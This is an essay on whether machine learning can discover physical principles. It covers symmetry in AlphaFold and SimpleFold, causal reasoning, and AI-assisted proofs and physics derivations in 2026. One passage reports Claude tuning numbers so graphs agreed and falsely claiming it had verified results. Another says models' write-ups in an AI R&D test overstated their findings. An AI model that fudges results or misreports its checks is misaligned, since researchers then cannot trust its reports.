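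A later part of AlphaFold 2 treats each amino acid as a rigid body and positions these bodies using a form of attention that does not depend on the protein's overall orientation. DeepMind's tests suggested that this symmetry mattered less than people had assumed. Replacing that form of attention with a simpler one reduced accuracy only slightly, unless the researchers also stopped the program from feeding its output back in for refinement.

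AlphaFold 3, from 2024, kept the triangles but dropped the rigid bodies and the rotational symmetry. It starts with randomly placed atoms and gradually removes the randomness, and it learned from randomly rotated examples to deal with different orientations. This design lets it handle DNA, drugs and metal ions without special rules for each. Brehmer and colleagues cite AlphaFold 3 as a prominent case in which developers saw no benefit from equivariance.

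The change led to structural errors. Many molecules come in mirror-image forms, left-handed and right-handed, and living things mostly use only one. In a test on small molecules bound to proteins, 4.4 per cent of AlphaFold 3's predictions had the wrong handedness, even though the input specified the correct one. It also sometimes placed atoms on top of one another. Its developers reduced such mistakes by penalising them when choosing among several candidate structures.

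SimpleFold, which Yuyang Wang and colleagues at Apple published in 2025, dropped the triangles too. It consists of standard transformer blocks and has up to three billion parameters. On a set of recently solved structures, it reached about 95 per cent of AlphaFold 2's scores on most measures, though it was further behind on a harder set. But most of its roughly nine million training structures were predictions by earlier programs, including AlphaFold 2. It also used a language model, already trained on many millions of protein sequences, to encode its inputs. As with weather models trained on ERA5, some of the prior knowledge had moved from the architecture into the data.

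Some of the triangle operations may still be worth the computation they require. Also in 2025, Jeffrey Ouyang-Zhang and colleagues removed one of AlphaFold 3's two kinds of triangle operation and kept the other. Their program was about as accurate as comparable ones and much faster.

Built-in symmetry probably matters less for predicting protein structures than for predicting forces, because people use the predictions differently. A predicted structure is correct whichever way it faces, and the program produces it once. A simulation uses predicted forces hundreds of thousands of times in succession, so small inconsistencies can build up.

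Neither kind of program necessarily learns why molecules bind. In 2025 Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill tested this with an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They changed every amino acid touching the ATP into glycine, the smallest one, which removes most of what holds the ATP in place. AlphaFold 3 and three similar programs still put the ATP in the same pocket. When the researchers instead filled the pocket with phenylalanine, a bulky amino acid, the programs still tended to put the ATP there, sometimes overlapping other atoms.

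The programs had evidently learned that proteins of this family hold ATP in this position, and gave too little weight to the forces that keep it there. Masters and colleagues inferred from chemistry, not from laboratory measurements, that the altered enzymes would not hold ATP in the same way, but a prediction that puts two atoms in the same space is certainly wrong. Building in rotational symmetry would not have helped, because it ensures only that a prediction rotates with the molecule, not that the prediction is correct. RoseTTAFold All-Atom, one of the four programs, has this symmetry built into part of its architecture and made similar mistakes.

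### Exact symmetries and approximate rules

*Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) notes that strong physical priors may encode incorrect or incomplete physics. That risk is small for an exact symmetry if the network receives everything that affects the outcome. Falling objects behave the same in every orientation only if the direction of gravity rotates with them, so Brehmer and colleagues supplied that direction as an input.

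Designers also have to choose the right symmetry. A molecule and its mirror image have the same energy, apart from a minute effect of the weak force, so a network that predicts energies can treat them alike. A network that predicts protein structures cannot treat mirror images alike, because it could not then distinguish the left-handed amino acids of living things from right-handed ones.

The evidence favours building both rotational symmetry and energy conservation into networks that predict forces for long simulations. The best equivariant networks have lower force errors than the transformers tested so far, and they need fewer of the computationally intensive calculations that supply the training data. A general-purpose transformer is a reasonable choice when speed matters more than a small gain in accuracy, or when the task is to produce a single structure and there are millions of training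 examples.

Approximate rules are better built in as soft biases than as hard limits. Most networks for atomic forces ignore atoms beyond a fixed distance, often 6 to 12 Å, although electrical forces reach further. The transformer of Kreiman and colleagues had no such limit. Its early layers attended mostly to atoms within roughly the range that designers usually set by hand, and its later layers attended to more distant atoms when an atom had few close neighbours. It also predicted that the attraction between two water molecules declines smoothly as they move apart, without the sudden break that a fixed limit can cause. A hard limit would have prevented it from learning either the adjustable range or the smooth decline.

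Learning a symmetry from examples also becomes harder as the symmetry becomes larger. Three numbers describe any rotation of a molecule, so randomly rotated copies soon cover the possibilities fairly well. In lattice field theory, physicists calculate the strong force on a grid of points, and the equations are unchanged by a separate transformation at every point, each described by eight numbers. A grid with 16 points along each of four dimensions has 65,536 points, so it takes over half a million numbers to describe a transformation of the whole grid, and no set of examples could cover the possibilities. The writer Michael Nielsen cites this field as a counterexample to Sutton, based on reports from Kyle Cranmer and Danilo Rezende that their networks needed the symmetry built in.

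Most subjects have no exact symmetry to build in, and designers have little theory for choosing a softer bias that suits their data. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026) reports that choosing an architecture or training method for a given data set still relies largely on trial and error. Researchers have found principled ways to make this choice only in simple settings, such as functions whose inputs are all 0 or 1.

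## Can systems trained on data produce theory as well as predictions?

Choosing a network by trial and error is good enough for people who only want predictions. Physicists also want theories, which explain why things happen and apply to cases their authors never considered. Mitra asks whether scientists could do without theories, since an interpolating method with enough observations can predict as well as any other method. Scientists would collect more data whenever conditions changed. Mitra thinks this might work in narrow engineering problems but would not produce scientific knowledge.

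### The view from the window

In a 2012 interview, Chomsky imagined closing the physics department and feeding endless video of the view from a window into a large computer. The computer would predict "what's gonna happen outside the window next", probably better than a physicist could. He objected that scientists had never before counted a close approximation to unanalysed data as success.

Mitra thinks such a system would not find laws, because an interpolating learner has no procedure for selecting a few important details and ignoring the rest, which is how physicists found them. Galileo, for example, rolled polished balls down smooth grooves because friction and air resistance hide the regularity in how things fall. A network trained on videos of falling leaves would have to reproduce all the fluttering that air resistance causes.

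In Cranmer's example of what can happen when a network receives everything, a network trained to detect pneumonia in medical images relied on text in the background instead of the lungs. Such text can identify the hospital that took the picture, and some hospitals see more pneumonia than others, so the text helps predict the diagnosis within the training data but gives a doctor no information about the disease.

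Mitra's argument is strongest against the nearest-neighbour method, which gives every number in its input the same weight. Deep networks give some details more weight than others. The pneumonia network made no use of the lungs, but its training still selected details by how much they helped with the images it had. Besides selecting details, Galileo decided what to observe, a decision that people made for the networks in nearly all the experiments described so far.

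A machine might be able to learn which models and evidence to consider. The 4gravitons physics blog post *Microdosing Vibe Physics* points out that a program could in principle compare every possible model with all the evidence, but would never finish. Physicists narrow the search by considering models like those they have studied and evidence that puzzles their colleagues. The post argues that people still do this better than AI. But if physicists acquire these habits from experience, a system trained on data might acquire them too.

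### What a record of barometer readings leaves open

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who helped to develop the mathematics of cause and effect, has a more exact objection. Suppose that a town has recorded its barometer every morning for 1,000 days, along with whether a storm followed:

| | Storm | No storm |
|---|---|---|
| Needle low | 240 days | 60 days |
| Needle high | 60 days | 640 days |

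A storm followed on 80 per cent of the days when the needle was low, so the barometer is a good predictor. Now suppose that someone holds the needle at "low" every day. If the needle causes storms, they will follow on 80 per cent of days. If the approaching weather moves the needle, holding it changes nothing, and storms will come on 30 per cent of days, as before:

$$P(\text{storm}\mid\text{needle is low})=\frac{240}{300}=0.8,$$

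$$P(\text{storm}\mid\text{someone sets the needle low})=0.8\ \text{ or }\ \frac{300}{1000}=0.3 .$$

Both theories reproduce the table exactly, and so does the true explanation, which is that falling air pressure both moves the needle and brings the storm. Another million days of readings would not show which of the three is right, but we can tell because we know how barometers work.

Pearl arranges such questions on a "ladder of causation". The lowest rung is about what we can expect when we observe something, the next is about what would happen if we intervened, and the highest is about what would have happened if things had gone differently. We generally can't answer questions on one rung using only information from the rung below. With Newton's law of gravitation, we can answer all three kinds of question about planets. For example, we can calculate how Jupiter would move in an orbit twice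 as large, which we could not do with Ptolemy's circles.

The town could settle its question by holding the needle on randomly chosen days. Pearl's argument therefore applies only to learning from passive records, and a learner that carries out experiments can escape the limit it describes. But someone has to think of the experiment first, and Pearl argues in *Radical Empiricism and Machine Learning Research* that choosing one requires a hypothesis about what each option would show.

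Pearl accepts that radical empiricism may describe evolution correctly, but considers it a bad strategy for research, because evolution is too slow and much scientific knowledge is already available. He does not claim that knowledge has a source other than experience, but he warns against equating its content with its origin in the senses. He and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio discussed whether causal reasoning is just one more inductive bias for machine learning. Pearl thinks machine learning should instead supplement causal inference, and that a researcher who has never seen a causal model is unlikely to find one in data.

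### Breiman's two cultures

The best-known defence of prediction is *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001) by Leo Breiman, a statistician who had worked for years as a consultant. It describes two ways of thinking about how nature turns inputs into outcomes. Members of the first culture assume a simple formula, fit its parameters and draw conclusions from them. Breiman estimated that 98 per cent of statisticians belonged to this group. Members of the second treat the process as unknown, look for any algorithm that predicts outcomes, and judge it on data not used to fit it.

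Breiman argued that conclusions drawn from a formula are about the formula, and are unreliable if it describes nature badly. Many formulas may also fit equally well. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five predictors from 30, and dozens of the resulting formulas may have nearly the same error but differ on which predictors matter. In data on 155 hepatitis patients, a standard formula had an error of 17.4 per cent in predicting who would survive. Breiman's random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, had an error of 12.3 per cent and ranked different measurements as the most important. Breiman concluded that the forest, although nobody could read it as an equation, was the better guide to the disease because it was more accurate.

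David Cox, another leading statistician, replied in the same journal that people often need predictions for conditions unlike those in their data. One of his examples was predicting how cancer rates would change if doctors used X-rays 10 per cent less. That change is an intervention, so a model's accuracy on patients from the existing records would not show that it can predict the effect.

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), the philosopher Emily Sullivan defends opaque models in a different way. She argues that not knowing how a model works inside is seldom the main obstacle to understanding. The amount of evidence connecting the model to the thing it represents matters more. Doctors have independent reasons to think that a mole's appearance indicates whether it is cancerous, so a network that classifies photographs of moles can add to their understanding. A network that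 supposedly detects sexual orientation from faces cannot explain anything, however accurate it is, because nobody has established what connects facial appearance to sexual orientation.

Sullivan's account explains why the pneumonia network failed, since the network used details that had no medical connection with the disease. It also shows how much of the understanding comes from outside the network. A network can detect a pattern, but people have to find out why it exists, usually with theories and experiments they already have.

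### Simplicity as a learned taste

Scientists who prefer theory to prediction often say that a good theory is simple. Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025), in *Is Ockham's Razor Losing Its Edge?*, re-examined this preference after complex models had succeeded at predicting protein structure and weather. They treat simplicity as a stand-in for qualities scientists want, such as accurate predictions, ease of interpretation, ideas for further research and low cost. Simplicity does not always accompany these qualities. An overparameterised model can predict well, and a simple model may leave out something that matters only in a new setting. They conclude that science sometimes needs complex models, and that simple and complex models can complement each other.

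This weakens simplicity as a general rule but doesn't weaken the case for general relativity. Mercury's orbit supported the theory because the theory allowed only one value for the unexplained part of the advance of Mercury's perihelion. That is a strength whether or not anyone finds the equations simple.

Cranmer suggests that models seem simple only because they use tools that have already proved useful. If so, every model that now seems simple once seemed complex, and rejecting a model because it looks complicated could mean rejecting the next standard tool. A machine could then also learn from experience to prefer simple models, by learning which pieces of earlier models are worth reusing.

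Cranmer and others in Polymathic AI, a collaboration that builds foundation models for science, have evidence for a modest version of this. They trained one transformer on many kinds of physical simulation, then adapted it to a system that combined features of those it had seen. The transformer needed fewer examples than a network trained from scratch. Even training on videos of cats helped, presumably because cats, like fluids, move continuously through space. Such a network acquires a prior from earlier data, much as physicists learned Hooke's law from springs. So far this prior is very general, and far from anything like the equivalence principle.

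### Proofs from models trained on text

When Mitra wrote in 2021, neural networks were known mainly for recognising patterns. Language models also learn from data, yet in 2026 they began to prove theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove for generations.

One of these is the Riemann hypothesis of 1859, which concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread. If $\pi(x)$ is the number of primes up to $x$, a standard estimate is

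$$\operatorname{Li}(x)=\int_2^x\frac{dt}{\log t},$$

and the hypothesis is equivalent to the statement that the estimate is never off by more than a constant times $\sqrt x\,\log x$. Computers had already tested it in more than 12 trillion cases without finding an exception. Mathematicians had good reason not to count that as proof. From $x=8$ upwards, $\operatorname{Li}(x)$ is larger than $\pi(x)$ in every case anyone has calculated, yet John Littlewood proved in 1914 that the order reverses infinitely often. The first reversal may not occur until $x$ has more than 300 digits. This is Leibniz's point that no number of instances can show that something must be true.

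On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. Alpöge guided the approach, but told Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, reported that the proof was more than 250,000 pages long. It was released as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks that every step follows from earlier steps and the axioms of mathematics. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean community certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

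Loupia (2026) reported in *Claude aide un chercheur à proposer une preuve de l’hypothèse de Riemann* that, at that point, several specialists had run the proof through the checker but none had yet understood it. Four days later, a 76,000-line version appeared, less than 0.5% of the original length. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein also confirmed that version in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Although a checker accepts a proof of any length, people are much more likely to learn from one they can read.

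The next result concerns linear operators, which turn vectors into other vectors, as matrices do. Any square matrix of complex numbers with at least two rows maps some direction into itself. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded operator on a separable Hilbert space, the usual infinite-dimensional setting, similarly maps some closed subspace into itself, apart from the zero vector alone and the whole space. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a paper, signed by Claude, with an operator that has no such subspace. The paper was only five pages long, short enough to read from the start. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

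### Who did what in the physics results

The best-documented example from physics concerns gluons, the particles that carry the strong force. Physicists calculate the probability of a collision's outcome from a quantity called its amplitude. Each gluon can spin in one of two senses, plus or minus, and according to the textbook argument, the simplest contribution to the amplitude is zero when only one gluon is minus. Each of the $n$ gluons has a vector that describes its spin, and each vector must be paired with another of these vectors or with a particle's momentum. With one minus gluon, physicists can choose the vectors so that none can pair with another. Every vector then needs a momentum, but at most $n-2$ momenta are available.

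That choice of vectors becomes impossible when the momenta line up in a particular way. Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026), in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, showed that the amplitude then need not vanish. After removing standard factors, they found for three and four gluons

$$A_{123}=s_{12},\qquad A_{1234}=\tfrac12\,(s_{23}s_{41}+s_{12}s_{34}),$$

where each $s$ is $+1$ or $-1$, depending on the momenta. Five gluons take eight terms and six take 32.

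According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026), the physicists worked out these cases by hand. GPT-5.2 Pro then simplified their results for one kind of decay, found a pattern and proposed a formula for any number of gluons. An internal OpenAI model found the same formula and proved it in about 12 hours. Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) adds that Andrew Strominger, one of the physicists, chose the problem, that an earlier model had failed on it, and that the group spent a week checking the solution and writing it up. OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026) describes how they later extended the result to gravitons with the model's help.

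The physicists had doubted the textbook argument before the model was involved. The gluons' momenta exist only as complex numbers or in a spacetime with two time dimensions, so nobody can observe these collisions directly. The formula is a new consequence of the established theory of gluons and does not change that theory.

In another project, Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, had Claude Opus 4.5 do all the calculations for a paper on the debris from collisions between electrons and positrons. The usual approximations break down at one point in the range of possible shapes for the debris, and the aim was to correct the prediction there. Schwartz chose a problem he was confident he could solve himself, and instructed Claude only through text. The work took two weeks instead of about a year, and produced predictions that experimenters can test.

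Schwartz also had to check everything. Claude adjusted numbers to make graphs agree and reported that it had verified results when it had not. The formula the whole paper depended on was wrong because Claude had copied it from a different physical system. Schwartz needed hours to find the error, but Claude corrected it after a short instruction. Asking other models to check the work helped, but in a few places all three models missed the same terms.

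Other results began with questions that people had posed. Skuse (2026) reports in *Nobel Prize-winning physicist and team use Claude AI to solve decades-old math* that Giorgio Parisi and Francesco Zamponi used Claude to explain a mathematical relationship they had found a decade earlier in the physics of jamming, the study of how packed grains lock into place. Anthropic's *Claude solves two open problems in the physics of black holes* (2026) includes a calculation that physicists had set up more than 20 years earlier.

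By October 2026 such calculations needed little supervision. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished problems from specialists, each of which would take a leading expert about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them without hints, at an average cost of under $3. Some of its correct answers initially seemed wrong because the experts' own solutions contained errors. Andreas Karch, who had written one of those solutions, says in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) that he now sends the model one of his old papers every day, and that it finds something to comment on in almost all of them.

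Whole research projects remain harder. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) tested 22 models on 56 projects that required them to review the literature, make a plan, carry it out and write a paper. The best model passed 46 of 168 attempts, or 27 per cent. The models' main weaknesses were loose reasoning and poor judgement about what to try; they seldom lacked knowledge. Chandra and colleagues similarly found that models asked to suggest new problems dwell on details that physicists find dull and are slow to replace an intractable question with an easier one that is still interesting.

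A test outside physics shows how hard invention is when only experiments can settle whether an idea works. The research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a method for training neural networks that would match a recent human method they had not seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, after experiments costing thousands of dollars. The models' write-ups overstated their findings. Two newer models, which already knew of the human method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

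### Is a machine's proof a priori?

A language model acquires its abilities from text, and often from rewards for answers that a program can check, as the Chinese company DeepSeek described for its R1 model in 2025. But the reason to believe the Riemann hypothesis is the proof, not the model's training, and the proof's steps are valid regardless of how they were found. In 1938 Reichenbach distinguished how someone arrives at a result from how they justify it. Here the training is empirical, but the theorem's justification doesn't depend on any observation of the world.

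The gluon formula began as an inductive guess, like the expectation that $\operatorname{Li}(x)$ stays above $\pi(x)$ forever. GPT-5.2 Pro extended a pattern from the first few cases to all $n$, and the proof then made the number of checked cases irrelevant. But if a model gives an answer without a derivation, we can trust it only because similar answers have been right before, for example in 49 cases out of 50.

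Philosophers have disagreed about knowledge that depends on computers since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used one to prove that four colours are enough for any map. Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that nobody could survey the whole proof, so our belief in the theorem rests partly on a computer experiment. Tyler Burge replied in 1998 that we can be entitled to rely on a computer as we rely on memory, without making the theorem an empirical claim. Descartes had noticed the same problem with relying on memory in long deductions, and advised going through the steps repeatedly until one hardly needed it.

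Tymoczko is right that a person who accepts the Riemann proof because a checker passed it relies on facts about hardware and software. That affects how the person knows the theorem, but the proof itself is still a priori. People also still have to read the theorem's statement, because if a definition in it were mistaken, the checker would correctly certify a proof of something else.

The proofs therefore partly support both empiricists and rationalists. A learner that starts without mathematical knowledge can acquire the ability to prove theorems, which counts against the claim that such knowledge must be innate. But reason, rather than experience, still justifies the theorems. Hume could accept both points, because he held that mathematics concerns only relations between ideas. The gluon formula is likewise a consequence of a theory, and only experiments can show that gluons in nature obey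 it.

Mitra's argument about interpolation does not rule out these results, because language models do not interpolate their training data. His doubt about physical law concerns matters of fact, which no proof can settle.

### Theory absorbed from text

One reply is that these systems are hardly empiricist, because their data consist largely of human theories. Physics provides good evidence for this. Chandra and colleagues also tested the models without internet access, and GPT-6 Astra still solved 46 problems. Many depended on formulas from specialist papers, so it had evidently memorised much of the literature. Learning from human theories also avoids Pearl's objection about passive records. A model can answer the barometer question correctly from what people have written about how barometers work, without inferring any cause from a table.

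A network may have weak priors when training begins, but it has very strong ones after training on physics papers. A student who has read the same papers is in a similar position, and the student still gets credit for later results. Memory alone also cannot explain a proof that had not appeared in any text.

In *PHYRD*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked five models to derive published results and then to work out what would follow if the theoretical conditions were changed. Scores ranged from 49 to 68 per cent on the published results and from 19 to 74 per cent on the altered ones. The lowest score fell sharply, as one would expect from a model that depends on familiar derivations, while the highest rose slightly. The two sets of problems may have differed in difficulty, but at least one model could evidently reason from premises that the literature had not worked through.

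### What would count as a new principle

A system can show that it has discovered a physical principle only if it did not start with that principle. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has suggested training a model only on material from 1911 or earlier and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity. Researchers would also have to report what physical knowledge they supplied. The networks that recovered Newton's law of gravitation started with his laws of motion, while the transformer trained only on orbits did not find the law.

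A principle should do more than make correct new predictions, since the Titius–Bode rule did that for the positions of Uranus and Ceres. It should also apply to phenomena of a different kind, as Newton's law of gravity applies to both the moon and a falling apple, and predict the results of untried interventions, without new adjustable numbers for each case. The forces learned from dusty plasma meet part of this standard, because they corrected two common assumptions about real particles. But people designed the experiment, chose the form of the equations and drew the conclusions.

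GPT-6 Astra failed only one problem in TheoPhysEval, the one that most resembled finding a law. The task was to find a differential equation that would produce a given curve, and no other model solved it either. A single problem is little evidence, especially since the solution depended on a play on words in the question, but Chandra and colleagues included it because researchers do have to infer the underlying physics from imprecise data.

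A candidate principle would also need an experiment to test it. *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (虎嗅网, 2026) describes a 1,147-page machine proof about Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind the strong force, which passed review but confirmed what physicists already assumed. It also reports that researchers have used GPT-6 Astra to develop a new proposal for quantum gravity. A proof checker can't determine whether nature follows that proposal, and *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (虎嗅网, 2026) notes that the machines needed to observe quantum effects of gravity are far beyond present technology.
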